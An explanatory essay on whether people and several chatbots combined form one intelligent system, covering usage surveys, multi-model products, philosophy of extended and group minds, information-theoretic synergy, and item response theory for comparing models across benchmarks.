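# Several chatbots used together: whether they form one intelligent system, and how to measure what they can do

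## How people and products use several chatbots together

A chatbot is a product that lets people talk to an AI system in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the most widely used, and its rivals include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Every chatbot runs on at least one model, a trained AI system that turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output, such as an answer. Many people use more than one chatbot, and some companies sell products that use several models to handle a single request. Whether such a combination does better than its best part, and whether it makes sense to call it one system, depends a good deal on how the parts are connected.

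The number of chatbots a person uses can differ from the number of models behind them. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, can draw on both OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. Someone who asks ChatGPT a question and then goes to Copilot for a second opinion may therefore get both answers from GPT models. Copilot alone may also produce a report that both companies' models worked on.

A combination is two or more models, with or without a person, plus the method that joins their work. The definition includes the method because the same two models can produce different results depending on whether they answer separately or one revises the other's draft. Each model or person in a combination is a member.

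Testing whether a combination of chatbots beats its members requires giving them all the same tasks under the same rules. A benchmark does this with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), a survey of chatbot users, lists some familiar ones. MMLU has questions from 57 academic subjects, GSM8K has school-level math word problems, and HumanEval has programming tasks scored by whether the code passes a set of tests. The Chatbot Arena, another well-known source of rankings, is not a benchmark in this sense, because visitors bring their own questions and vote between two unlabelled answers.

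### Four forms of combined use

The simplest practice is to divide tasks among chatbots. In Tom's Guide's *Reddit users aren’t picking one AI chatbot anymore*, the journalist Amanda Caswell says she uses ChatGPT for quick brainstorming, Gemini for work involving Google documents, and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, for finding sources. She chooses the chatbot for each task and combines the results herself, and no text passes between the models unless she copies it over.

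Another way to use several chatbots is to ask them all the same question. Caswell also recommends trying one task on two or three chatbots to see which suits it. A tenant who wants to know whether a landlord may keep a deposit might type the question into ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and compare the replies. Only the tenant receives the answers, so if two models agree, neither has copied from the other, although both may have picked up the same mistake from similar training data. The tenant then chooses one answer or takes something from each. A bad outcome can come from the models or from the tenant, who may have picked a wrong answer when the right one was on the screen.

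When one chatbot checks another's work, the second model's input contains the first model's output. For example, a job applicant might have ChatGPT write a covering letter, paste it into Claude and ask for the weak points, then revise the letter by hand or take the list of faults back to ChatGPT. The review may catch errors, but it may also let a wrong claim stand because it is fluently worded, or object to something that was right. The order of the models matters, unlike when they answer separately. The applicant still carries the text between them and decides which objections to accept.

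When a product combines models automatically, software passes text between them and makes most of the decisions the user would otherwise make. For example, an office worker types one request for a market overview and receives one report. To produce it, the software may have picked a single model for the request (routing), collected several answers and had a model write a new one from them (synthesis), or sent a draft to another model for review. What the models pass to each other depends on the product's design, and the worker may see little of it.

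This form is the easiest to test because the software follows a set procedure, so a tester can rerun it on a benchmark and compare the scores. A combination that relies on the tenant's or the applicant's judgment changes with the user, and its score reflects that person's skill as well as the quality of the models.

Several products of this kind were available in 2026, and the accounts of how they work come from the companies that sell them or from launch announcements:

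- Perplexity's Model Council puts a query to three models at once and has a synthesizer merge the answers and mark where they agree or conflict, according to Product Hunt's *Model Council in Perplexity*.
- Critique, a mode of Researcher, the part of Copilot that writes longer reports, has a GPT model write the report and Claude go over it a second time, as Microsoft explains to its users.
- Council, another mode of Researcher, has an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a complete report, which a judge model then compares, in the description by gauravanand (2026), in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, on Microsoft's company blog.
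- OpenRouter's *Fusion* gives a prompt to a panel of models with web access, and a judge model turns their responses into one structured analysis.
- Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* looks to the customer like a single model, while software behind it coordinates several models on each complex task.

Council automatically questions the chatbots and compares their reports, but it leaves part of the combining to the user. Microsoft shows both full reports next to the summary so that the user can choose one or take material from each.

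### How common the practice is

Most surveys count how many chatbots a person uses, which is a looser thing than using them together. The broadest figures for the United States come from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research institute, which surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report that 49% of adults use chatbots. They also give the share of all adults who use each of seven named products: 44% for ChatGPT, 24% for Gemini, 17% for Copilot, 14% for Meta AI, 8% for Grok, 6% for Claude and 3% for Character.ai. The sum is

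44 + 24 + 17 + 14 + 8 + 6 + 3 = 116.

Counting each person once for every chatbot product they use gives 116 users per 100 adults. Only 49 of every 100 adults use chatbots, so the average user uses about 2.4 products (116 ÷ 49).

That average combines answers from different people. Gottfried and colleagues asked everyone about ChatGPT, but they asked half the sample about Claude, Copilot and Character.ai and the other half about Gemini, Meta AI and Grok, so nobody answered for all seven. The average can still be calculated from the sum of the shares, but counting the people who use exactly two or exactly three products would require complete answers from each person. The figure of 2.4 is also too high if some people use Copilot or Meta AI inside another program but answered no to the general question about chatbots, because they would add to the sum of 116 without being counted in the 49.

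If we set that complication aside, at most 5% of adults can be using chatbots without using ChatGPT, since 49% use chatbots and 44% use ChatGPT. Gemini is used by 24%, so at least 19% must use both, which is nearly four in ten chatbot users. Age makes less difference than the totals suggest. The shares in Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) add up to only 55% among people aged 65 and over, but only about a quarter of that group use chatbots at all, so those who do use roughly 2.2 products each on average.

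The larger limit is that Pew asked which chatbots people "ever use". Someone who mostly uses ChatGPT and opens Gemini twice a year can truthfully name both, and their answer doesn't show whether they ever used the two on the same problem.

Phone usage records give a much lower number. *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a brief from Apptopia, a company that sells app data, covers American users in the second quarter of 2026. It counts an app only if the person opened it at least five times within a month. By that standard, 86% of users had one chatbot app, 11% had two and 3% had three or more. That is about 1.2 apps per user, half of what the Pew figures imply. Earlier in the year, Blacker's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), which also used Apptopia's data but counted an app after a single opening, put the share with at least two apps at about 20%. The result clearly depends on how use is defined. App counts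 also miss browser use, so someone who has ChatGPT on their phone and uses Copilot in a browser at work is counted as using one chatbot.

Apptopia also followed people who had one chatbot app and downloaded another, comparing their daily time in the old app during the 30 days before and after the download. In three of the four pairings it looked at, people kept using the new app and spent more time in the old one than before. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, whose time in ChatGPT fell by 13.5%. So people seem to add a second chatbot more often than they replace the first, at least in the first month.

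Most AI enthusiasts use more than one chatbot. Awan and colleagues collected 388 responses in late 2025, mainly through Reddit forums on AI and professional networks, and asked which chatbots people had actively used in the past six months. The respondents were a self-selected convenience sample. In the survey's main wave, nearly 80% used AI chat daily or almost daily, and half were software developers or students. The 170 active users with complete data had used 2.83 platforms on average; 82.4% had used two or more, 52.9% three or more, and 7.1% six or seven. These figures cover only those 170 users, although Tom's Guide attributes them to all 388 respondents.

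Awan and colleagues conclude that people treat the products as interchangeable utilities, so it would be rash to read the use of several chatbots as teamwork among them. Among the 45 Claude users who rated their satisfaction, those who used more platforms tended to be less satisfied with Claude (a rank correlation of −0.39). The researchers suspect that these people were still looking for something better. For ChatGPT and Gemini, the correlation was weak and not statistically significant.

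A similar doubt applies to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*, which presents consumers as switching chatbots by task. For learning and self-improvement, 70% of the AI users in its data turned to ChatGPT and 60% to Gemini, so at least 30% must have used both for that purpose. ChatGPT leads in all five kinds of task listed, by 3 to 12 percentage points. If most people used Gemini for the same kinds of task and ChatGPT for the rest, Gemini should lead in at least one of the five. Individuals could still divide their tasks between the two in different ways, which these totals would not show.

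Large companies commonly have several AI products. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of American business decision makers, including 500 at companies with 5,000 or more employees. Of these large companies, 27% ran a single main platform, and roughly half kept a small roster of approved tools for different needs. Over the previous year, 44% had added a platform and 5% had reduced the number. These answers describe whole organizations, and a given employee may use only one of the tools. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* cites a finding that 81% of chief information officers have three or more families of models, including models their companies are only testing.

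Two software vendors have published records of actual use. Okta, which handles employees' logins, analyzed data from more than 20,000 organizations and found that a majority of its business customers used more than one AI platform in June 2026. Datadog, which monitors software, reports in *State of AI Engineering* that more than 70% of the customers it studied, who numbered over a thousand, used three or more models. Both firms sell tools that become more useful as customers adopt more AI products, and Datadog acknowledges that its customers are not a representative sample.

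Datadog also counts models, whereas Okta counts suppliers, so two versions of Claude count as two in Datadog's data. Some of the variety comes from customers adopting new versions quickly but retiring old ones slowly. GPT-4o, by then an old model, was still the most common one in the data for March 2026. A company that uses several models does not necessarily use them together on one request. In the applications that Datadog classes as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps or with the help of tools, 59% of requests involved only one service call.

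A survey by the investment firm Amplify and the software companies Notion and Vercel comes closer to the forms of use described above. It drew 1,053 responses in May and June 2026 from people who build with AI, and the largest groups were founders or technical chiefs, and AI engineers. Notion and Vercel sell software to the kind of people who answered. Asked how they choose a model for a task, 44% said that they go by the type of task, 26% that they run several models and compare the outputs, and 11% that they go by cost. These three answers account for the 81% who use several models, while 13% use only one. Dividing tasks among models is therefore the most common practice in this group, but about a third of those who use several models give the same task to more than one. The published answers have no category for having one model check another's work, so it remains unknown how often even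 these developers do that.

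## What would make a person and several chatbots one system

A developer who runs three models on one task and compares the outputs could be a person using three tools, or one part of a four-part system. Such a system might itself be intelligent, hold a view on a disputed question and deserve credit for a right answer, whereas if the models are only tools, those descriptions apply only to the developer. Philosophers argued over such cases long before chatbots existed, and their work and a branch of information theory supply three tests: whether the parts are coupled closely enough, whether the whole holds a coherent set of views, and whether the parts jointly carry information that none of them carries alone.

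The results differ between the tenant who compares three chatbots in browser tabs and the office worker who types into one text box that uses several models.

### Coupling

The argument for counting tools as parts of a mind starts from how people use them. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) uses the example of the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into slots. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to select it, and about 1,000 in the head. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits at all, so they use it for some of the thinking they would otherwise do in their heads. Clark and Chalmers hold that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it should also count outside it. Player and game then form a coupled system, in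 which each influences the other, both play an active causal role, and removing a part lowers performance.

Their better-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. His counterpart Inga simply remembers the address. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind, and Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. They list four features that make his case clear:

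- Constancy: Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook where it would be relevant.
- Access: he can get at the information without difficulty.
- Automatic endorsement: he accepts what he reads there as soon as he reads it.
- Past endorsement: the entry is there because he consciously accepted it at some earlier time.

Clark and Chalmers call the requirement of past endorsement arguable and the other three crucial.

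The tenant's tabs give easy access to the chatbots, except during outages or when usage limits apply. Constancy depends on habit, and someone who opens Gemini twice a year doesn't have it. The main obstacle is automatic endorsement, since the tenant asks three chatbots the same question because no single reply is good enough to accept on sight. Comparing answers may be sensible, but Otto accepts his notebook entries without checking them. The replies also fail the condition of past endorsement, because the tenant has never seen them before. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail several of these conditions for most people, except possibly those who were unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting.

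The single box does better on automatic endorsement because the office worker sees one report, usually with no sign that the models disagreed, and so is less likely to doubt it. By this criterion, a product becomes more fully part of its user's mind as the user checks it less. A high score for coupling therefore doesn't show that the worker gets better answers.

A chatbot's ability to converse, which a notebook lacks, does not by itself prevent it from forming one system with a person. Clark and Chalmers allow that one partner in an unusually interdependent couple may hold beliefs for the other, and that a diner's regular waiter may store the diner's beliefs about favourite meals. In their view, such cases depend on a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility, and language provides most of the connection. They also accept that intermediate cases may have no definite answer. In a later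 interview, which Stephen Downes quotes on his website about learning, Clark says he expects people to extend their minds routinely with personalized AI, provided that the information stored outside the brain is properly integrated with what the brain knows. Switching among chatbots makes this integration harder because each product keeps a record of only its own conversations.

Other philosophers deny that being coupled to a thinker makes something part of the thinking. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa joke that on Clark's view a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it was coupled to a mathematician. They think Clark neglects what goes on inside the pencil, the Rolodex or the phone. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, they add that defenders of the extended mind pay too little attention to what makes a process cognitive.

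The blog post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010) quotes Clark's answer that calling a single part "cognitive" is almost unintelligible. A neuron isn't cognitive by itself either, so on his view a pencil can be part of a cognitive system without being cognitive itself. This seems right about neurons, but Clark still has to explain why a mathematician and a pencil form a cognitive system when a mathematician and a raincoat don't. Part of the explanation comes from what *Enacting Media* describes as the "second wave" of the theory, which gives less weight to the likeness between outer tools and inner processes. On this version, tools matter because they complement the brain by doing what it does badly or not at all. That suits chatbots better than the comparison with Otto's memory, since few people could produce a sourced market overview in their heads in two minutes. *Generative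 midtended cognition* (2024) goes further and proposes a separate category for generative AI, alongside extended cognition, with drawing and writing as the examples.

Unlike a pencil, a chatbot turns a question into an answer through a long internal process. If that process is cognitive, it is cognitive without the tenant's help, and the tenant and the three chatbots look like four thinkers in conversation. If it isn't, then by Adams and Aizawa's reasoning, connecting it to the tenant cannot make it cognitive. Neither possibility makes the tenant and the chatbots one mind.

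Distributed cognition, the approach of Edwin Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), looks at how people, artifacts and established practices coordinate cognitive work between them. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* contrasts this with the approach of extended mind theorists, who ask when an outside resource belongs to one person's cognitive system. Hutchins studied ship navigation, which a crew does together with charts and instruments. The tenant and the office worker both qualify by this standard, since the tenant coordinates the work by hand and software coordinates it for the office worker. An office with a filing cabinet qualifies too. The approach is useful for describing how the work gets done, but its standard is too broad to distinguish the tenant's case from the office worker's.

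The models inside a product can also be more or less coupled to one another. If a router sends each request to a single model, the others have no influence on the answer, and the two-way interaction that Clark and Chalmers require is missing. If one model drafts and another reviews, the first influences the second, and the second also influences the first if the draft goes back for revision. Sakana Fugu is harder to classify. Sakana AI describes it as a language model trained to call other models, and copies of itself, from a pool whose members are "entirely swappable", so that work can continue if one supplier withdraws access. Removing any one member of the pool should therefore do little harm, whereas Otto is lost without his notebook. Only Fugu's coordinating model seems to have a position comparable to the notebook's.

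### Coherent agency

A company can sign a contract, change its plans and stand by a policy that no single employee would have chosen. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a well-known account of such group agents in *Group Agency* (2011). *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) applies this account to AI, suggesting that several AI agents might form a group whose beliefs and aims differ from those of its members. For the group to literally have beliefs and aims, its views must be consistent with one another, and taking a vote among the members doesn't ensure that they are.

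Suppose the landlord owes the tenant the full deposit only if the tenant left the flat clean (p) and paid all the rent (q). Three models each judge p, q and the joint claim "p and q".

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | yes | yes |
| Model B | yes | no | no |
| Model C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each model's answers are consistent, but the majority answers are inconsistent with each other: the flat was clean, the rent was paid, and these are not both true. A tenant who asked the combined system for its reasons would get two premises that together contradict its conclusion.

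Majority voting can produce a contradiction even when each model is consistent. A consistent model can accept at most two of the three claims "p", "q" and "not both". Three models can therefore give six acceptances in total, enough for each claim to get two votes and pass. Requiring more than two thirds of the votes for each claim prevents the contradiction, because passing all three would take more acceptances than the models can give. With three models, however, "more than two thirds" means all of them, so in the example the combination would have no view on any of the three claims. The threshold also rises with the number of premises. With nine premises, ruling out a contradiction of this form takes more than nine tenths of the votes.

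Other ways to avoid the inconsistency give up the separate vote on every claim. The combination can vote on p and on q and deduce the rest, in this case that the landlord owes the deposit. It can vote only on "p and q", in this case deciding that he doesn't, and take no position on p or q separately, which leaves it with a verdict but no reasons. Or it can adopt all of one model's answers, so that the other models affect only the choice of model.

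These procedures also make different mistakes. Suppose each model is right about each premise 70% of the time, independently of the other models and of the other premise. If both premises are true, voting on the premises leads to the right conclusion in about 61% of cases and voting on the conclusion in about 49%. If both are false, voting on the premises wrongly affirms the conclusion in about 5% of cases and voting on the conclusion in about 2%. Which procedure is better depends on how often the premises are true and which mistake is worse.

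A synthesizer can avoid the contradiction within a single reply if it considers the claims together and detects the conflict. An agent also has to stay consistent from one day to the next, so a combination would need a record of what it has already affirmed, a way to detect when a new answer contradicts that record, and a rule for which of the two to give up. Products that route each request to one of several models risk inconsistency even if each model is consistent, because the models may disagree with each other. A worker whose Monday question goes to one model and whose Tuesday question goes to another may then get conflicting answers from the same product.

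It is hard to tell from public evidence whether existing products manage this over long periods. Sakana AI quotes an executive at a customer company who said that Fugu kept a stable persona through long sessions in which other models drift. That is one customer's impression, selected by the seller, and a system with a stable persona can still make inconsistent claims about the world.

In the browser-tab case, the tenant is the coherent agent. The ChatGPT tab has no record that Claude gave a different answer unless the tenant pastes it in. The tenant notices the conflict, decides which reply to believe and remembers the decision next week. The office worker's product can take over some of this, at least within one report, and the more of the reconciling its software does, the closer it comes to group agency. Council is a partial exception because it leaves the final choice to the worker.

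A set of parts can also achieve something together without being an agent. Tomašev and colleagues point to financial markets, where prices combine the information of many traders although the market has no plan. A system may therefore not need coherent views, which is a reason to look for a measure of how parts work together that doesn't depend on beliefs.

### Integration

Information theory offers such a measure. It treats the members' outputs as sources, and the question is how much they reveal about some result. The unit is the bit, the amount of uncertainty that the answer to a yes-or-no question removes when both answers are equally likely. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the information that two sources carry about a result into four parts:

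total = unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + redundant + synergistic.

This is called partial information decomposition. Suppose the result is a fair coin toss, which carries one bit of information. If source 1 is a copy of the result and source 2 never changes, the whole bit is unique to source 1. If both sources are copies, the bit is redundant, because either source alone gives the result. Now suppose the sources are two separate fair coin tosses and the result is whether they differ (an "exclusive or"). The whole bit is then synergistic, because seeing both coins determines the result, while seeing only one leaves the odds even. Checking whether two documents agree has the same structure, because neither document alone is enough to tell.

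To measure mixed cases, Williams and Beer first define the redundant part. For each possible result, they take the smallest amount of information that any source provides about it, then average these amounts over the results. Any information a source provides beyond this redundant part is unique to that source, and the rest of the total information is synergistic.

The definition is open to dispute, and others have proposed different ones, so any figure for synergy depends on the definition used. The number of terms also grows quickly, from four for two sources to eighteen for three, such as a person and two chatbots. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, proved that a rival two-source definition cannot extend to more sources within Williams and Beer's scheme unless some terms become negative, and it is unclear what a negative amount of information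 would be.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used this approach to find out when a group of AI agents is more than a collection of individuals. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 played a game in which each agent guessed a whole number every round, and the group won when the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate or see one another's guesses, and they did not know the size of the group. They learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding 5, the sum rises by 50 and overshoots, and it can undershoot in the same way when they all lower their numbers. The group does better if some agents change their numbers and others keep theirs.

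Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received an invented persona with an occupation, a personality and values. In the third, they received a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. He measured whether two agents' guesses together predicted the pair's next guesses better than either agent's guesses did alone, whether the group's error predicted its own future better than the separate guesses did, and how well the guesses of three agents predicted the group's next error. To rule out chance, he compared the results with data shuffled so that guesses no longer matched the agents that made them, or so that different agents' guesses no longer lined up in time.

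Some synergy appeared in all three conditions, but the effect becomes clear only when Riedl pools the groups or looks at the typical value. On the measure based on the group's error, only about 3.5% of individual groups reached the usual 5% level of significance, which is no more than chance would produce. The conditions differed more sharply in whether the coordination concerned the goal. Sets of three agents predicted the group's next error only in the groups instructed to think about the others. Pairs of agents were enough to account for that prediction, so there was no sign of an effect that required three. Agents with personas settled into more distinct roles than agents without them, and the added instruction made the roles more distinct still.

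Although coordination improved, success rates did not differ significantly among the three conditions, and neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself. Groups that had both did better, which fits Riedl's reading that members need a shared aim as well as different contributions. The evidence that the instruction raised success by increasing synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). In preliminary trials, each additional agent cut the odds of success by about 8%. A lone agent could solve the problem by halving the range of possible numbers with each guess, and Riedl does not claim that groups beat a single agent. He tested only one kind of task. When he repeated the experiment with other models, three larger ones gave broadly similar results, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to stop overshooting. Some agents running on Qwen3, a model that reasons at length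 before it answers, got stuck in endless loops.

Agents can coordinate without exchanging messages, as long as they all receive feedback on a shared result. The tenant's chatbots normally get no such feedback. Each answers once, and its next reply depends on the others only if the tenant reports back to it. A product that passes drafts between chatbots has the necessary channel, although Riedl's groups that were given only the rules also had one and made little use of it.

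Synergistic information alone does not show that a channel is in use. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) points out that there is substantial synergistic information under any rule by which a pair succeeds whenever either partner would have succeeded. Suppose a person and a chatbot are each right on half of all questions, independently of each other, and someone always picks the right answer if there is one. Knowing whether each partner was right then gives 0.81 bits of information about whether the pair succeeds. By Williams and Beer's measure, 0.31 bits of that are redundant, none are unique and 0.5 are synergistic, even if the partners never exchanged a message.

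A pair can also show synergy without doing better than either partner alone. If the same person tosses a coin each time to decide whose answer to hand in, the pair is right half the time, as often as each partner alone, yet there are still 0.31 bits of synergistic information. Riedl and Weidmann recognize this problem and look separately at the questions on which person and AI disagreed, to see whether people favoured the correct side more often than they would by choosing blindly. So a tenant who picks well among three tabs can show a lot of synergy with models that have had no contact with each other. In a software product, a tester can check for contact more directly by replacing the messages between the models with messages from unrelated requests and seeing whether the result gets worse.

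### General intelligence spread over many systems

If several models can form one system, that system might be able to do things that none of its members can. Tomašev and colleagues apply this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a general-purpose AI system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. They think AGI may first arrive as a "patchwork", a network of agents that have complementary skills but each fall short of general intelligence, whereas most safety research assumes it will arrive as one very capable model. Eric Drexler made a similar argument in 2019 for a collection of limited AI services.

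In their example, a coordinating agent produces a financial report. It sends one agent to search for news and company filings, a second to extract the figures and a third to analyze the trend by running code, and then it writes the summary. They argue that such arrangements make economic sense, because the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks and cheaper specialists are good enough. Common standards for exchanging messages between agents make these arrangements easier to build.

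The example is weaker than the general argument. Each agent in it is limited mainly by a missing tool, and a single model that could search the web, read documents and run code could write the whole report. A second premise has also weakened since they wrote. They noted that most models could not yet handle software tasks of more than about three hours. By November 2026 the evaluator METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. As single models become able to do more, fewer tasks require a group, though the argument from cost still stands.

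People can belong to the patchwork, but Tomašev and colleagues limit the role they can play. They concede that including a human could make the idea trivial, because a person already has general intelligence. In their view, a network still counts, in a weaker sense, if it hires people for narrow jobs but sets the objectives and coordinates the work itself. The tenant with three tabs doesn't meet this condition, since the tenant does both. The office worker's product coordinates the work, but the worker sets its objective. *GPT is all you need* uses a broader definition, "hybrid AGI", for people and AI agents in continuous partnership, with human minds as irreplaceable parts. By that definition, a skilled person with good chatbots comes close to qualifying, which is the triviality that Tomašev and colleagues want to avoid.

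They would look for a patchwork AGI in a network that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. Another sign would be lasting clusters of agents that communicate heavily with one another. They present this as a possible future and say it doesn't describe present-day networks.

Observers can draw a system's boundary wherever is convenient without accepting the sceptic's view that the system is nothing more than that boundary. Some of the technical literature comes close to the sceptic's view. Casadei (2023), in *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering*, characterizes a system by its interacting elements and a boundary. He suggests that engineers may find it useful to take a "collective stance", treating a group as a single organism, much as people explain a chess computer's moves by attributing goals to it. He adds that philosophers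 still dispute whether groups have intentions. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, represent people and AI agents as points in a network, and let one point stand for a whole group if the group behaves as a unit or if others treat it as one. They nevertheless regard collective intelligence as a property that emerges from the members' interactions.

*Generality* also depends on the observer's choices. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves, within its own formal definitions, that "this is AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how often each kind of task occurs. For example, a combination that scores 95% on mathematics and 55% on drawing averages 91% if nine tenths of the tasks are mathematics and the rest are drawing, but 75% if the tasks are split evenly. With a pass mark of 80%, the same combination passes in the first case and fails in the second.

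The sceptic is right that no fact about the tenant's browser determines whether to count four parts, three or one. But once someone has decided what to include in the system, some of its properties don't depend on the observer. Riedl's groups had ten agents, the same game and the same feedback in every condition, yet their coordination toward the goal differed with the instructions.

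## Comparing models that were used on different tasks

To test whether a combination of chatbots beats its best single member, we need to know which member is best. Everyday experience is a poor guide because people seldom give each chatbot the same work. Someone who trusts one model most may well save the difficult problems for it, and that model will then fail more often.

Suppose a developer sends most of the hard tasks to model X and most of the easy ones to model Y, and counts how many each solves.

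| | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 48 of 80 (60%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 67 |
| Model Y | 10 of 20 (50%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | 82 |

Y solved 15 more tasks in total, but X had a higher success rate on both kinds of task. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If each model kept its success rate on each kind of task, Y would have solved 58 of the 100 tasks that went to X, and X would have solved 88 of the 100 that went to Y.

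The surest way to make the comparison fair is to give both models every task, so that a hard task counts against both equally. This doubles the number of runs, and few people will pay for a second answer when the first was good.

Random assignment avoids that drawback. The developer tosses a coin for each new task, and over time both models receive about the same share of hard ones, including tasks that are hard for reasons nobody recorded. However, the results are noisier. If half of all tasks are hard, X should solve 77.5% and Y 70%. With 100 tasks each, the margin of error on that difference is about 12 percentage points, so the better model could easily score lower. About 260 tasks per model would reduce the margin to 7.5 points, the size of the difference.

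Developers can adjust for difficulty using records they already have. Weighting hard and easy tasks equally gives the same 77.5% and 70%, but the result depends on how accurate the difficulty labels are. If the hard tasks given to X were harder than the other hard tasks, its 60% still understates its ability. Labelling difficulty after seeing which tasks failed makes the adjustment circular. Most people's records have no difficulty labels, so they have to estimate difficulty from the results.

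### Item response theory

Exam boards met this problem long ago, since pupils who sit different papers still need comparable grades. Their solution was item response theory, which estimates the ability of those tested and the difficulty of the questions together. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* recommends that AI researchers learn from psychology, which developed the theory to separate true ability from test difficulty. A common version is

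P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the question's slope. When θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the question's difficulty has a 73% chance, a model two units above has 88%, and a model one unit below has 27%. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above has an 88% chance. A question with a steep slope therefore separates models just above its difficulty from models just below it, and one with a slope near zero doesn't separate models by ability.

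The formula can be rearranged into the logarithm of the odds:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b).

If a is 1 throughout the developer's records, X leads Y by 0.41 units on the hard tasks and by 0.75 on the easy ones. An estimate that assigns each model a single ability would put X's lead between these two values, even though Y solved more tasks.

Nobody knows the three quantities beforehand, so a computer starts with a guess for each, calculates how probable the recorded right and wrong answers would be, and adjusts the values until those answers are as probable as possible. This works as long as the tests overlap, even though the estimated abilities depend on the estimated difficulties and vice versa.

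For example, model M scores 73% on one test and model N scores 73% on another. All questions have a slope of 1, and within each test they are equally difficult. A third model, L, scores 50% on the first test and 27% on the second.

1. The scale has no natural zero, so set the difficulty of the first test to 0.
2. L scored 50% on that test, so its ability is also 0.
3. L scored 27% on the second test, so the second test's difficulty is 1.
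4. M is one unit above the first test, at 1. N is one unit above the second, at 2.

N is the stronger model and should score about 88% on the first test, where M scored 73%. Shared questions can also link two tests, just as a shared model can. If both tests contain the same twenty questions, M's and N's results on those twenty put the models on one scale, and the remaining questions can then be placed on it. Without shared models or questions, the second test could be any amount harder or easier than the first, and it would be impossible to tell from the scores whether M or N is better.

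The link can also make the comparison wrong. Suppose the only model to take both tests specializes in the subject of the second, and scores 50% on the first and 73% on the second. The same arithmetic now gives the second test a difficulty of −1 and N an ability of 0, below M's. This form of item response theory assumes that one ability governs every question, which is not true of a specialist. One specialist distorts the result less when many models link the tests.

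Faulty questions cause a different error. Under item response theory, a question with a wrong answer key gets a high difficulty estimate, and a model that happens to match the key gets credit for it. In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models multiple-choice questions written by bioengineering researchers. They then asked experts to review the 20 questions that the fewest models got right, mixed with 20 that every model got right, without telling them which were which. The experts wanted to revise or remove 16 of the hardest 20 and 5 of the easiest 20, often because the wording was ambiguous or more than one answer was defensible.

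The method also works for people. Riedl and Weidmann use it to estimate collaborative ability, meaning how well a person does when working with an AI.

### Linking whole benchmarks

Most published results are average scores on a benchmark, with no record of individual answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each benchmark as one large question. Here θ is the model's capability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and the formula predicts the model's score.

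Their data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but included only 1,324 scores, so about four fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. To keep enough overlap, they left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5, set to reason at length, is at 2.65. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values account for an average of 81% of the variation in the actual scores. This is a good fit, but it is a weaker test than predicting scores that were not used in the fitting.

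Epoch AI, the research organization where three of the five authors work, turned the method into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it keeps up to date. Google DeepMind, which employs the other two authors, paid for the original study, and its Gemini models are among those ranked. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as an independent product, built from 41 benchmarks.

The ECI scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model qualifies if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information. The current version also gives a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08,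 but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

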